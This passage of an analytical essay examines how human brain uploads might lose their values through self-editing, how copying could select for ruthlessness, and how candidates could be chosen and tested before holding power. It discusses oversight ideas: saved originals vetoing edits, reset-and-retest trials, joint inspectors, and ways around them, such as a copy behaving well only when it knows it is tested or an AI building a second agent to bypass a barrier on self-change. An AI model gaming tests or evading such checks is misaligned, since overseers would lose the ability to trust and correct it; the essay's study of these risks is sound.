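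Whether an upload would keep its values also depends on exactly what it wants. Omohundro imagines a chess robot with a counter that records its wins. If the robot wants to win games, it will leave the counter alone, but if it wants a high number on the counter, it can change the number. Similarly, most kind people probably want others to stop suffering and also want to stop feeling upset about it. An upload that mainly wanted to stop feeling upset could get what it wanted by numbing itself.

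### Conflicting desires

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out in 1971 that people have desires about their own desires, which he called second-order desires. One of his examples is an addict who craves a drug but hates the craving. If a pill could remove the craving, this addict would have good reason to take it.

An upload that enjoyed power and was ashamed of enjoying it would have a harder choice. It could end the conflict by removing either the enjoyment or the shame. Each edit would satisfy one of its present desires and defeat another, so we can't use the argument about Gandhi to predict which it would choose. The choice might depend on its mood at the time. The upload could also make the change permanent, whereas a person who stops feeling ashamed may feel ashamed again later.

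People also knowingly do things that will change their values. Bostrom gives the example of someone who decides to have a child, expecting to love it for its own sake, although they don't yet care about it and may not even like children. He suggests that we often let our values drift because we don't know precisely what they are. Billions of people have become parents, so we know roughly how parenthood changes someone, but the first uploads to edit their motives would have no such experience to learn from.

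Even an agent with perfectly consistent goals might change them. Bostrom notes that an agent could make itself care about keeping its promises and let others verify the change, so that they would trust it. An upload could become one of Gauthier's constrained maximizers this way, though it would have a selfish reason to do so only while it still needed our trust. Omohundro describes a more worrying case that Carl Shulman thought of. An agent might give itself a desire to take revenge even when doing so would harm it, because enemies who knew about the desire would be afraid to attack. A kind upload with dangerous rivals could make this edit to keep the peace. Once the rivals were gone, it might not want to reverse the edit, because by then it would value revenge.

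### From one small edit to the next

Gandhi refuses the pill because it would change him so much at once. Scott Alexander's essay *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* describes a weaker pill that makes him 1 percent less reluctant to kill and comes with $1 million. Gandhi would still be extremely peaceful, and he could save lives with the money, so he accepts. He might set a limit of five pills. But the Gandhi who considers the sixth pill is only 95 percent as reluctant as the original, and he is comfortable going down to 90 percent. If he keeps extending his limit by five pills, he will have $100 million and no reluctance to kill after the hundredth.

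A wise Gandhi would foresee this and refuse the first pill, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend with instructions to destroy them if Gandhi took more than five pills. An upload would find the danger harder to foresee, because nobody could tell it what percentage of its values an edit would remove.

Small losses add up quickly if they compound, meaning that each edit removes a fixed share of whatever is left. If each edit keeps 99.9 percent of what mattered to the upload, the share left after 1,000 edits is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 percent:

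| Share each edit keeps | After 100 edits | After 1,000 edits | After 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically none |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

An upload that ran at 1,000 times human speed and made one edit to its motives per subjective day would make 1,000 edits in one calendar day.

These losses would not always compound. Edits that only improved an upload's memory for names might never affect its values. If edits changed its values in random directions, many of the changes would cancel. A thousand steps of 0.1 percent in the same direction add up to 100 percent, but a thousand such steps in random directions typically end only about 3 percent from the start, because the distance grows with the square root of the number of steps. An upload might also notice that it had become callous and repair the damage, as people sometimes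 do, if it still cared enough to want to.

The loss of values could also speed up. Each of Gandhi's pills makes him less reluctant to take the next one, and an upload that had weakened its conscience would be less careful about what it edited next.

Percentages are a crude way to describe how much of its values an upload keeps. An upload that lost all concern for 1 percent of people but kept all its concern for everyone else would, by one measure, have kept 99 percent of its concern, and it could still commit genocide.

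### How much human values change

People cannot edit their minds, but their values do change, and long-running surveys can show whether the changes accumulate. In *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022) asked 1,599 Dutch people seven times between 2008 and 2020 how important nine values were to them, including benevolence, power and security. They then checked whether people who had ranked high on a value still ranked high later. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to the others, and 0 would mean that earlier positions did not predict later ones. The correlation averaged 0.53 between consecutive surveys, which were one to three years apart, and 0.44 over the whole 12 years.

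If the changes had compounded, the correlation over 12 years would be about 0.02, the product of the six correlations between successive surveys. The actual correlation is about twenty times as high, so much of the apparent change from one survey to the next was probably noise in people's answers or temporary shifts. This is encouraging, but the correlation would also be high if everyone had become less kind by the same amount.

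Benevolence was more stable among older people, with a 12-year correlation of 0.49 among baby boomers but only 0.25 among millennials, the youngest group. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) likewise found in German data that values keep changing in adulthood, but more slowly than in youth. Someone uploaded at 60 might therefore have more settled values than someone uploaded at 20.

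Changes in personality also partly cancel out. Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, combined surveys of 166,971 people in four countries. Average agreeableness, the broad trait closest to kindness, was 0.22 standard deviations higher at 90 than at 15. But it rose and fell between those ages, and the yearly changes add up to 1.48 standard deviations, counting rises and falls alike. Some of the yearly changes may be errors in the estimates, and averages for age groups cannot show how much any one person changed.

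Wright and colleagues also asked 887 Americans how much various things change over a lifetime. The respondents expected personality to change less than nearly everything else on the list, including health, income and self-esteem, but it changes about as much as many of those things. People who volunteer for uploading may similarly be too confident that they will stay the same.

Human values may be fairly stable partly because people keep the same brains, families and jobs for years. An upload could change all of these in an afternoon.

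### Improving a mind by trial and error

Uploads could edit themselves more safely if they understood how their brains produced their values, but the first uploads probably would not understand this. Salamon compares the brain to spaghetti code, software so tangled that a change in one place can have unexpected effects elsewhere. An upload could improve itself without this understanding, much as evolution improved its ancestors. It could make 1,000 copies of itself, alter each one slightly at random, test them all on hard problems, keep the best, and repeat.

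This method selects for high scores, regardless of what happens to the copies' values. A copy that worried less about other people might concentrate better and win. Even a change that had no effect on the scores could spread if it happened to occur in a copy that also had a useful one. The upload could measure problem-solving in an hour, but it would have no quick test of how a copy would treat people at its mercy.

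Salamon warned in passing during a talk, without giving evidence, that once someone starts editing, "the brains can become inhuman fast". Bostrom makes a similar but more cautious point, that an upload's values could easily become corrupted as its abilities are enhanced. Nobody has altered an emulated human brain, so we don't know how closely intelligence and values are connected in one.

Most random changes to a working brain would make it worse, so each round of changes would produce many damaged minds, which the upload would presumably delete. An upload willing to do this to copies of itself would have to be unusually callous or believe that it owed them very little. Uploads with more scruples would refuse, so the most enhanced uploads would tend to come from people who already had fewer.

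An upload might need to edit itself by trial and error only until it was clever enough to find a safer method. It could then protect its values, but only the ones it had by that point. If each round of edits kept 99 percent of the original values and losses compounded, 82 percent would be left after 20 rounds and 37 percent after 100. Long pauses between rounds would help by giving each improved version time to look for a safer method.

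### Which changes people want

An upload that understood its own brain would still have to decide what to change. In four studies, Riis, Simmons and Goodwin's *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals* (2008) found that young, healthy people were much more reluctant to take drugs to enhance traits they considered fundamental to who they were. Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008) lists the 19 traits in order. People considered reflexes, rote memory and wakefulness the least fundamental, and self-confidence, empathy and kindness the most.

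This suggests that an upload would hesitate to tamper with its kindness. But Riis and colleagues asked about enhancing these traits, so their participants were reluctant even to become kinder. And when an advertisement described a drug as enabling people's fundamental selves instead of enhancing them, people were as willing to enhance fundamental traits as other ones. An upload could similarly persuade itself to remove its doubts by thinking of the edit as a way of becoming who it really was.

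People also give moral improvement low priority. *Do People Want to Be More Moral?* asked 800 people how much they wanted to change various traits in themselves, and asked 958 people who knew them well how much they wanted them to change. Both groups wanted less change in honesty, compassion and fairness than in anxiety, sociability and productiveness. *What's In It for Me?*, a study of nearly 1,000 people in Britain, found two reasons. People thought they had fewer moral faults than other faults, and they expected moral improvement to do less for their happiness and goals than other improvements would.

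People are open to moral improvement, but they tend to choose other changes when they have to set priorities. In *Do people's desires to change their personality traits vary with age?*, a survey of 6,800 adults, at least 78 percent of people at every age wanted more of each of the five main personality traits, including agreeableness. In *Does realizing strengths, insight, and behavioral practice through a psychological intervention promote personality change?*, a trial of 1,523 adults, each participant picked one trait to change with the help of a coaching app. About 27 percent wanted fewer negative emotions, 26 percent wanted to be more conscientious, and 25 percent wanted to be more extraverted. Less than a quarter chose one of the other goals, which included becoming kinder.

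People who want to change their personalities do so slowly. According to *Change goals robustly predict trait growth* (2020), people with a strong wish to become more extraverted gained only about 0.16 standard deviations more in extraversion over 16 weeks than people whose wish was average. For agreeableness, the difference was about 0.05. An upload that could edit itself directly could change at once, without that time to reconsider.

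Drugs that alter motivation are the closest thing people have to such edits. Millions of people take semaglutide and similar drugs, which make them want less food. Like Frankfurt's addict, many wish they did not have the desire the drug weakens. Such changes can be what a person wants and harm no one else.

Dopamine agonists show how an edit made for one purpose can also change motives. Patients with Parkinson's disease take these drugs to move more easily, but the drugs also act on the brain's reward system. In a 2010 study of 3,090 patients, Daniel Weintraub and colleagues found compulsive gambling, shopping, eating or sexual behavior in 17 percent of those taking the drugs and 7 percent of those not taking them. American labels for the drugs warn that patients may not recognize the behavior as abnormal, and advise doctors to ask both patients and caregivers about it. An upload that edited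 itself to move or think better might likewise need someone else to notice that its motives had changed.

Side effects can also be welcome. *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention* cites an analysis of 207 studies in which treatment for mental health problems also changed patients' personalities, mostly by making them less prone to negative emotions and more extraverted.

### What a ruler might remove

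These studies suggest that few uploads would set out to become less kind. An upload in power would more likely remove whatever made its work unpleasant or slow:

| Edit | Why a well-meaning ruler might want it | What might be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Less fatigue | To work longer | A reason to delegate or retire |
| Less doubt | To decide faster | A reason to listen to critics |
| Less guilt | To bear painful decisions | A warning that it has done wrong |
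| Less distress at suffering | To avoid burning out | Part of its motive to help |
| More patience | To wait for slow biological people | Perhaps some urgency in emergencies |

Removing fatigue would probably seem like the most harmless edit, since people think wakefulness has little to do with who they are. An upload might make that edit first and see it go well, which would make it more confident about the next one.

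Guilt would be more dangerous to remove. Taya Cohen and colleagues found that people who feel guilty easily tend to behave less unethically at work, though this is only a correlation. A ruler could still make a reasonable case for feeling less guilt. Someone who has to choose which of two cities gets scarce medicine will feel terrible either way, and the feeling may make the next decision worse. Surgeons learn to stay calm while operating, and most still care about their patients. But their training leaves their capacity for guilt in place, and colleagues can object if they become indifferent.

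Some edits would make biological people safer. A fast upload that made itself more patient would be less tempted to act without waiting for their permission. Other people might edit an upload to improve its morals before it held power, which raises the separate question of who would choose the changes.

### Saved originals, review and delay

An upload could save an exact copy of itself before its first edit. Before each change, it could run that copy, explain the change and ask for its approval.

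Requiring the original to approve the total change would protect the upload from the series of small steps that ruined Gandhi. If each version compares an edit only with the version just before it, a limit of 1 percent per edit doesn't limit the total change. If the original accepts no more than 5 percent in total, the thousandth edit must meet the same standard as the first. The original does the job of Gandhi's friend, who could enforce the limit because he had not taken any pills.

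The friend also held Gandhi's possessions, but the saved original would have no power unless someone gave it some. An edited upload would use its new values to judge any proposal to restore the original, and would probably refuse for the same reason that Gandhi refused the first pill. Someone else would therefore have to keep the saved file and be able to enforce the original's decision, but nobody could enforce it against an upload with unchecked power.

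An upload might give itself a strong aversion to editing its own values. Omohundro expects such barriers to fail in an AI that sees an advantage in changing itself, because the AI could build a second agent to make the change or add a new layer of software on top of the old one. An upload would have no reason to look for such a workaround while it wanted to keep its values, but it might if those values had already shifted.

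The original might also struggle to understand what it was judging. After a year of our time, the edited version could be 1,000 subjective years older and far more intelligent. Because it would be the one explaining the changes, it could mislead the original without meaning to. Biological people who had dealt with the edited version could tell the original how it had treated them, as caregivers can report how a patient with Parkinson's disease behaves.

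The original could also reject changes for the better. A saved copy of a decent slave owner from 1750 might have been horrified to learn that its later self had become an abolitionist. It might have accepted the change after hearing the reasons, so the original should have time to think. At 1,000 times human speed, a subjective month of reflection would take about 43 minutes. But the original would change as it listened and reflected, so each review should start with a fresh copy of it.

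Using more copies of the original as reviewers would add little protection, because identical reviewers who saw the same evidence would all miss the same harmful edit. A panel that included uploads of other people and some biological humans would do better, but the biological members could not keep up with an upload that made edits every few minutes.

A waiting period would help prevent edits made in anger or grief. An upload that had just lost a friend might want to stop feeling attached to anyone, but no longer want this a subjective year later. Others could test an edited copy for a subjective year before giving it any power. At 1,000 times human speed, the test would take less than nine hours. A year might still be too short to reveal slow changes, and a copy that knew it was being tested would have a reason to behave well even if its values had changed.

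Edits could also be set to expire, so that the upload regularly returned to its old values and could use them to decide whether to renew each edit. Similarly, most drugs wear off, so a person who stops taking one can compare life with and without it. If edits instead lasted until the upload asked to have them removed, it would make that decision with the values the edits had given it.

Restoring the original loses everything the edited version has learned since the edit. The edited version may also be a person who does not want to die, although others could pause it instead of deleting it. And the original might make the same edit again. If an upload dulled its guilt because it had to make painful decisions every day, the restored original would face the same decisions and probably want the same relief.

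## Selection among copies for ruthlessness

If ruthless uploads made more copies of themselves than kind ones did, they would eventually outnumber them, even if no upload ever edited its motives. This is natural selection, and it needs only three conditions:

1. Uploads vary in how ruthless they are.
2. Copies inherit the character of the upload they came from.
3. Ruthless uploads leave more copies than others do.

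Inheritance would be much stronger among uploads than among people. Children get half of each parent's genes and have their own upbringing, whereas a copy would start with all of its original's traits, including learned habits that genes can't pass on. If an upload learned to cheat, every copy made from it afterward would start with that habit.

### How fast a ruthless type could spread

Suppose that for every copy an ordinary upload leaves in one copying cycle, a ruthless upload leaves 1 + *s*. The number of ruthless uploads divided by the number of others gives the odds of ruthlessness, and each cycle multiplies these odds by 1 + *s*. After *n* cycles:

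odds = starting odds × (1 + *s*)ⁿ

If the ruthless type starts as one upload in a million and has a 5 percent advantage (*s* = 0.05), its odds must grow about a millionfold to reach 1, the point at which it makes up half the population. At 5 percent per cycle, this takes about 283 cycles. If a cycle is one subjective month and the speed-up factor is 1,000, each cycle lasts about 44 minutes of outside time, and all 283 take under nine days.

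| Advantage per cycle | Cycles to reach half | Time at human speed | Time at 1,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 13,822 | About 1,150 years | About 14 months |
| 1% | 1,388 | 116 years | 42 days |
| 5% | 283 | 24 years | 8.6 days |
| 20% | 76 | 6 years | 2.3 days |

Biological people could easily notice the spread of ruthlessness too late. If ruthless uploads had a 5 percent advantage, an inspector who counted them once a week would find that they made up about 7 percent of uploads after the first week and more than 99.9 percent after the second.

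Screening out ruthless people beforehand would only briefly delay their spread unless it caught every one of them. A type that started at one in a thousand would reach half the population after 142 cycles. A test that made it a thousand times rarer would add about another 142 cycles, or about four days.

A trait that began in a single upload might also die out by luck. If the number of copies each upload left was random, a lone ruthless upload with a 5 percent advantage would have about a one-in-ten chance of founding a lasting line. But if one in a million uploads were ruthless, a population of a billion would include a thousand of them, and bad luck would almost never end all of their lines.

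### What would slow the spread

A hardware shortage would not be enough to stop selection. The formula describes proportions, so it also applies to a population that cannot grow, where each new copy replaces a deleted upload. Selection then depends on how often hardware passes from one upload to another.

Suppose instead that no upload loses the hardware it runs on, so copies can only fill new machines. If the amount of hardware doubles every month of outside time, and ruthless uploads get 5 percent more of the new machines per head than others do, the ratio of ruthless uploads to others rises by only about 2.5 percent a month. Ruthless uploads would need about 47 years to become half the population. A law against deleting uploads could therefore greatly slow selection.

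Employers could weaken inheritance by always copying a worker from the same saved file. Later copies would then not inherit any change in a copy on the job, such as becoming ruthless. Selection could still act through employers' choices between files.

A government could also give every upload the same copying allowance, which would eliminate the ruthless type's advantage if everyone obeyed. But uploads that broke the rule would spread more than those that followed it. Hanson thinks strong global limits on copying would need strong surveillance, which would be hard to manage.

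### Hanson's economy of copies

Hanson suggested in 1994 that fast, cheap copying might again make Darwinian evolution of human values a powerful force in history. His book *The Age of Em* describes the economy in which this would happen. According to *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of the book, Hanson expects nearly all uploads to descend from a few hundred to a thousand people, with billions or trillions of copies of each. He calls the copies of one person a clan.

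Choosing 1,000 people to scan from a world of 8 billion means taking one in 8 million, so that choice could shape the uploaded population more than anything that happened later. If the choice had nothing to do with ruthlessness, and one person in a million were ruthless, there would be only a 0.1 percent chance that the thousand included a ruthless person. But if one did get in, that person would make up a thousandth of the starting population.

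Hanson expects almost all wages to be within about four times the cost of running an upload, so a clan that is slightly less productive than its rivals may be unable to pay for its hardware. He told Gizmodo that small gains in efficiency would therefore displace existing behavior more than they do today.

However, Hanson expects most uploads to be temporary copies that do one short task and then end. These copies would leave no descendants, so selection would act mainly on the long-lived uploads that employers copied them from. If employers replaced those long-lived uploads only every ten subjective years, 283 cycles would take about 2.8 outside years, longer than Hanson expects the whole era of uploads to last. The nine-day figure is therefore closer to a worst case than a forecast.

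### Whether ruthlessness pays

The 5 percent advantage is only an assumption so far, but one reason to take it seriously is that ruthless uploads could gain an advantage just by keeping money that kind ones give away. An upload that gave 5 percent of its income to people in need would have 5 percent less to spend on copies than an equally productive upload that gave nothing.

A kind upload might avoid this disadvantage by spending all its income on copies during the competition and giving money away afterwards. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, examines the more general "strategy-stealing assumption", which holds that agents with good values can gain resources in all the ways others do and put them to better use later.

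Carlsmith thinks the assumption may well be false. Good agents may refuse to lie, steal, or use profitable methods that make others suffer. They may also have to spend resources protecting frail biological humans. Agents who never ask whether they are doing wrong may move faster. Waiting also does little for anyone who needs help now. An upload that put off its generosity for two outside years would spend 2,000 subjective years acting as if it had none, and might not become generous again.

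Millidge (2025), however, argues in *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* that competition often produces cooperation, because a group whose members help each other can beat rivals who fight alone. Millidge traces human friendship and anger at cheaters to this kind of competition. The talk is about AI, but uploads would meet several of its conditions for cooperation. They would deal with one another repeatedly, remember past conduct, and communicate easily.

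The advantage of ruthlessness may also shrink as it becomes more common. Cheats exploit trusting neighbors, so they do worse as they meet more cheats and as their victims learn to defend themselves. Suppose the 5 percent advantage shrinks by 2 percentage points for every 10 percent of the population that becomes ruthless. It then disappears when a quarter of uploads are ruthless, and ruthlessness stops spreading. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection. It would prevent a complete takeover, but a population that was one-quarter ruthless would still be dangerous.

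Employers would have their own reasons to want trustworthy workers, which would give a clan of copies a strong incentive to police itself. A clan with a million copies might earn an extra $100 a year per copy because it is known to be honest. If one copy stole $1 million and employers stopped trusting the clan, its members would together lose $100 million a year. Hanson therefore expects the most productive uploads to be conscientious and agreeable, and expects older uploads to lie less and commit fewer crimes.

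In another Econlib post (2016), Caplan asks why employers wouldn't mostly copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who serve without complaint. If he is right, selection would favor servility over ruthlessness. But an obedient population is safe only if the people giving the orders are benevolent. Milgram's experiments suggest that obedient people can do a great deal of harm when told to.

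A good reputation also protects only people whose opinions matter to employers. An upload could be honest with customers and loyal to its colleagues, yet care nothing about biological people who have no work to offer it. A reader commenting on Millidge's talk makes a similar point about corporations, which keep contracts and build reputations but do not matter for their own sake. The reader thinks a world of nothing but corporations would be dead, even though it would be full of cooperation.

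Millidge's argument also depends on agents having roughly equal power. The most successful type might therefore be a version of Hume's sensible knave, which cooperates reliably until it no longer needs others. We would have almost no chance of telling this type from a benevolent one by watching ordinary competition.

### Shulman's superorganisms

Selection could act on groups of copies as well as on individuals. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that it would favor superorganisms, whose members are willing to die for the group. The argument goes as follows:

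1. Using a fresh copy of a rested worker for each short task, and deleting it afterwards, could multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than an hour.
2. Improving uploads by trial and error, through training as well as editing, could mean deleting thousands or millions of copies.
3. Uploads that care mainly about their own survival would try to escape deletion. Those that identified with their copies, or put a shared cause above their own lives, would accept it.
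4. A group of willing copies could also keep its loyalties fixed by regularly replacing its members from a thoroughly tested saved version.
5. When wages barely cover the cost of hardware, even a modest gain in productivity lets such a group outbid everyone else.
6. A country that banned these practices would fall behind. If economies double within weeks, it would soon have to lift the ban or risk domination by a country that had none.

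Shulman thinks some people already have suitable attitudes. In a survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned toward the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Someone who believes this might regard being deleted and replaced by a copy from last night as no worse than forgetting an evening of drinking.

Shulman also considers a war in which a surprise attack would destroy the enemy completely, but the enemy's retaliation would kill 90 percent of the attackers. People who value their own lives would not attack, but a superorganism might, because it could replace its lost members on captured hardware. Even a selfish upload might take the risk, though, if it had a safe backup and would lose only its latest memories.

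In a seminar on the same argument, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman compared superorganisms to social insects. A worker ant will die defending its nest and will also kill ants from other nests. Selection would favor members of a superorganism who sacrificed themselves for the group, but whether they were ruthless toward outsiders would depend on what the group wanted. A superorganism made from a benevolent person could be unusually reliable, but if the original person were cruel, it could be unusually hard to stop.

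Shulman points out that the same abilities could solve coordination problems. Two countries that distrust each other could send joint teams of inspectors, made up of copies loyal to each side, to look for forbidden weapons or experiments. All the inspectors would see the same evidence, and any of them could raise the alarm. Their messages would be short and public, making it hard to hide codes in them. Regularly restoring the inspectors to saved versions would erase any military secrets they had learned, so each country could let them in safely.

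A superorganism could also supply one police officer for every resident. Shulman notes that such a force could protect a liberal constitution or enforce a permanent tyranny.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* (2011). He divides Shulman's case into two arguments and rejects both. The general argument is that evolution favors groups with shared values because they coordinate better. The specific one is that uploads could share values unusually easily.

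Hanson objects to the general argument on several grounds. He says that successful animals and human organizations share values closely on a small scale but much less on a large one, as members of a team have more in common than citizens of a nation do. People who want exactly the same thing can still coordinate badly. We also may not be able to separate a mind's values from the rest of it. As parts of a large group adapt to different circumstances, their values may change too, and finding and correcting every change could take a lot of effort. Even if sharing values were worthwhile on balance, Hanson thinks it would make groups somewhat larger than they are now, but not large enough to include the whole world.

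Against the specific argument, Hanson says that making every worker a brief copy of one central upload would greatly reduce innovation. Copies that learn different jobs become different minds, and what they have learned may be hard to merge into one. The upload that is best at the average job may be much worse than a specialist at each particular job. Testing copies for loyalty doesn't solve this problem. He also thinks genetic and cultural evolution have already made people good at loyal teamwork, so pushing them further might weaken something else, such as mental agility.

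Finally, he argues that coordinating through shared values has costs, and that property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the same benefits at a lower cost. Before being copied, an upload could agree on what its copy would own and that the copy's life would end when it could no longer pay for hardware. This would favor people who accept such terms peacefully, but would require much less devotion than a superorganism does. Uploads would need property rights anyway to prevent other clans from robbing or enslaving them, and applying the same rules within a clan would cost little more.

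In a note added later, Hanson concedes that copies of one highly trained worker might fill all the jobs in a certain range, and that they would coordinate a little better because they shared values. He sees no reason for this to spread to much larger groups.

Hanson's reply is convincing against the claim that superorganisms must grow until one rules the world, but weaker against the claim that they could become dangerous. His evidence about scale comes from animals and people, and nobody can restore those to a saved version when their loyalties change. Shulman's groups could also preserve specialist skills by keeping a separate template for each job, though they would then have to keep all the templates loyal. Hanson's contracts work only if someone can enforce them, and a police force of identical copies might be very good at both enforcing contracts and seizing power.

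### Bostrom's remedy

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) asks whether anyone could stop competition from removing the things we value. His examples are about empty or joyless minds, not cruel ones. In one, uploads hire specialized software to do more and more of their thinking, until there may be nobody conscious left. In the other, uploads remain conscious but do nothing except dull work, because those that spend time on friendship, music or play fall behind. Bostrom doesn't predict either outcome, but says we have no good reason to trust evolution to avoid them.

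Human life is a poor guide to how selection would act on uploads. Men who wanted as many children as possible would donate to sperm banks constantly, but few do, because our desires evolved before sperm banks existed. Human populations also grow slowly, whereas a population of uploads could double within days, so any upload that wanted as many copies of itself as possible would soon be common.

Bostrom considers two ways to prevent this. The first is to stop dangerous types from appearing. Uploads could make copying errors very rare by checking each copy against its original, but minds would still change as they learned or gained new abilities. Some people alive today would also already be willing to give up everything else to make more copies of themselves.

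The other way is to change the rules so that the types we value do at least as well as their rivals. A government could tax harmful practices and subsidize valuable ones. If ruthless uploads had a 5 percent advantage, a tax of just under 5 percent on what they spent on copying would cancel it. But officials would have to know which uploads to tax, and practices are easier to identify than motives.

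No single country could do this for long if it reduced growth, because countries that put growth first would pull ahead. Selection would then act on countries as it does on individuals. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution. A singleton could be a dictatorship, a democratic world government, a stable alliance, or a shared moral code that included its own enforcement.

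Hanson doesn't think competition needs such a remedy. In *Earth a Status Report* he accepts that evolution will keep changing his descendants, including their values where necessary. Someone could consistently hold this view and still not want to live among those descendants.

### One ruler or many competitors

An upload with sole control over copying would be a singleton and could prevent selection among other uploads. It would still have to watch its own subordinates for what Millidge calls "mind cancer", in which parts of a larger mind begin to reproduce for their own benefit, as cancer cells do. The singleton could prevent this by regularly replacing its copies from a saved file, as Shulman suggests.

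Everyone's safety would then depend on that ruler's character, because no competitor, whether kinder or more ruthless, could displace it. Competition also removes some bad values and ideas, and a ruler without rivals would lose that correction. In *The Past and Future of Good and Evil*, Hanson argues that weak selection over the last few centuries has let human culture drift. A ruler that nobody could replace might drift too, in any direction.

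The timing of such a ruler's takeover would matter a great deal. In the worked example, a ruler picked at random from the population would have a one in a million chance of being ruthless at the start and a one in two chance after nine days, and would almost certainly be ruthless after two weeks. A real struggle for power would probably be worse than a random draw, because the ruthless would try harder to win. A singleton that formed late could therefore make permanent the ruthless values it was supposed to prevent.

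There are alternatives to a single ruler. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* names three things that could stop competition from deciding the future: a world government, strong cooperation between independent powers, or defenses so good that a group could ignore its competitors. Farming shows what can happen without them. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, so they won the fights over territory and their way of life spread. Some hunter-gatherers on remote islands kept their own way of life because no farmers could reach them.

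Assadi's argument also implies a minimum probability that competition will decide the future. If competition would certainly decide it when all three safeguards are missing, the probability is at least the chance that all three are missing. For someone who thinks each safeguard independently has an even chance of existing, that minimum is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 percent.

Cooperation without a ruler has worked on a small scale. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licenses, divided the water into numbered spots, drew lots for them, and moved one spot along each day. They enforced the system themselves, since anyone could see a boat in the wrong place. A secret copy running in a data center would be much harder to detect, so uploads would need something like Shulman's joint inspectors to enforce a similar agreement. Few governments could negotiate a treaty in nine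 days, so the inspectors would need to be in place before anyone could copy freely.

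## Choosing, testing and morally improving uploads before they hold power

If nearly all uploads descend from a thousand people or fewer, as Hanson expects, choosing those people well could protect everyone else more than any later law. A project could also test its candidates and try to make them kinder. It would have to do all of this before giving them power, because nobody could examine or edit an upload with unchecked power against its will.

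### Criteria for the first upload

Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, looked for lessons in how institutions had filled other unusual roles. From NASA's early astronaut programs they took the idea of a long training period, which would give candidates time to change their minds. From the Human Genome Project they took a rule against staff becoming donors, since staff might feel pressure to volunteer. They would accept volunteers between 21 and 65 who have no serious brain injury, no conviction for a violent crime, and none of several psychiatric diagnoses, including antisocial and narcissistic personality disorder. They propose three stages:

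1. The project advertises worldwide and collects basic facts and a short essay from each applicant.
2. Suitable applicants take personality and values tests, which are deliberately tedious to put off the half-hearted.
3. A small group lives with the researchers for as long as the project can afford.

Feygin and colleagues want to upload someone who is compassionate, averse to conflict and happy with life. Using a list of values by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, they favor people who care more about achievement, novelty and independence than about power or tradition, partly because such people tend to be happier. But achievement and power are next to each other on Schwartz's list, and people who value one tend to value the other. His "benevolence" also covers only people one meets often, while a separate value, universalism, covers everyone. Feygin and colleagues look for both, but universalism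 matters more because a fast upload would rarely meet a biological person.

Living with applicants is meant to show what they are naturally like, but they would be competing in front of the judges for something close to immortality. Good acts that required sacrifice from them before the project existed would be better evidence, as Glaucon's comparison implies.

Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, expects early uploads to be more ethical than most people, because more people would want to upload someone much better than themselves than someone much worse. Eth adds that psychologists and psychiatrists already know something about detecting antisocial tendencies. This expectation assumes that the public has a say in who is uploaded. Eth concedes that unethical people might have the means to upload themselves, and that if employers chose, profit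 would probably count for more than ethics.

### Who would volunteer

In *The dark path to eternal life*, Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues (2021) asked 1,007 adults to read a story about a scientist who moves his mind into a computer, neuron by neuron, until his body falls limp. They then asked how moral his decision was. People who scored higher on Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others coldly for one's own ends, tended to approve more. The correlation with approval was 0.18 for Machiavellianism, 0.15 for psychopathy and practically zero for narcissism.

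Laakasuo and colleagues had predicted that psychopathy would be the important trait. When that link proved fragile, they tried Machiavellianism instead, so the main result is exploratory. Their participants also judged a fictional scientist rather than saying whether they would volunteer themselves.

Still, a weak correlation can matter if only the most eager people volunteer. Suppose Machiavellianism has the same correlation of 0.18 with eagerness to be uploaded, both traits follow a bell curve, and the most eager 1 percent volunteer. Then about 6 percent of volunteers would be Machiavellian enough to rank in the top 2.3 percent of the population. *Does the dark triad predict intention to commit corrupt acts?* cites earlier studies in which people with Machiavellian, psychopathic or narcissistic traits were more willing to act corruptly.

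Approval of uploading was more strongly correlated, at 0.26, with willingness to kill or injure one person to save several. Someone can be willing to do this out of concern for others, but the revolutionary leaders who began many mass killings also thought their goals justified the deaths, so a project should not take this trait as a sign of safety. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues, 2023) notes that people who fear death also tend to approve of uploading. An upload with a strong fear of death would probably be reluctant to give anyone else control of its computers.

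A project could avoid some of these problems by inviting people who had not applied and letting them refuse. It would still have to choose people by their character, and in the payoff experiments honest leaders got worse as fast as other leaders.

### Testing, restarting and testing again

Because uploads are software, people could test them in ways they can't test human candidates. Salamon, describing joint work with Shulman, suggested that people could test an upload, reset it, and test it again before giving it a carefully limited role. Salamon compared this to the Panopticon, a prison design in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching. Shulman adds that testers could stage situations for the copies and inspect their software directly as they responded.

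Restarting the candidate from the same point would stop it from learning what the testers wanted and let them change one thing at a time. Suppose a candidate receives $1 million by mistake and returns it. The testers could restart from the same morning and make the owner unable to find out, then restart again and put the candidate in charge of the police. If it kept the money only in the later runs, its honesty had depended on the risk of being caught or punished. Testers could also compare the same person after ten years in office and after ten years in an ordinary job. Any consistent difference would be due to the office corrupting the person, not to who gets chosen for office.

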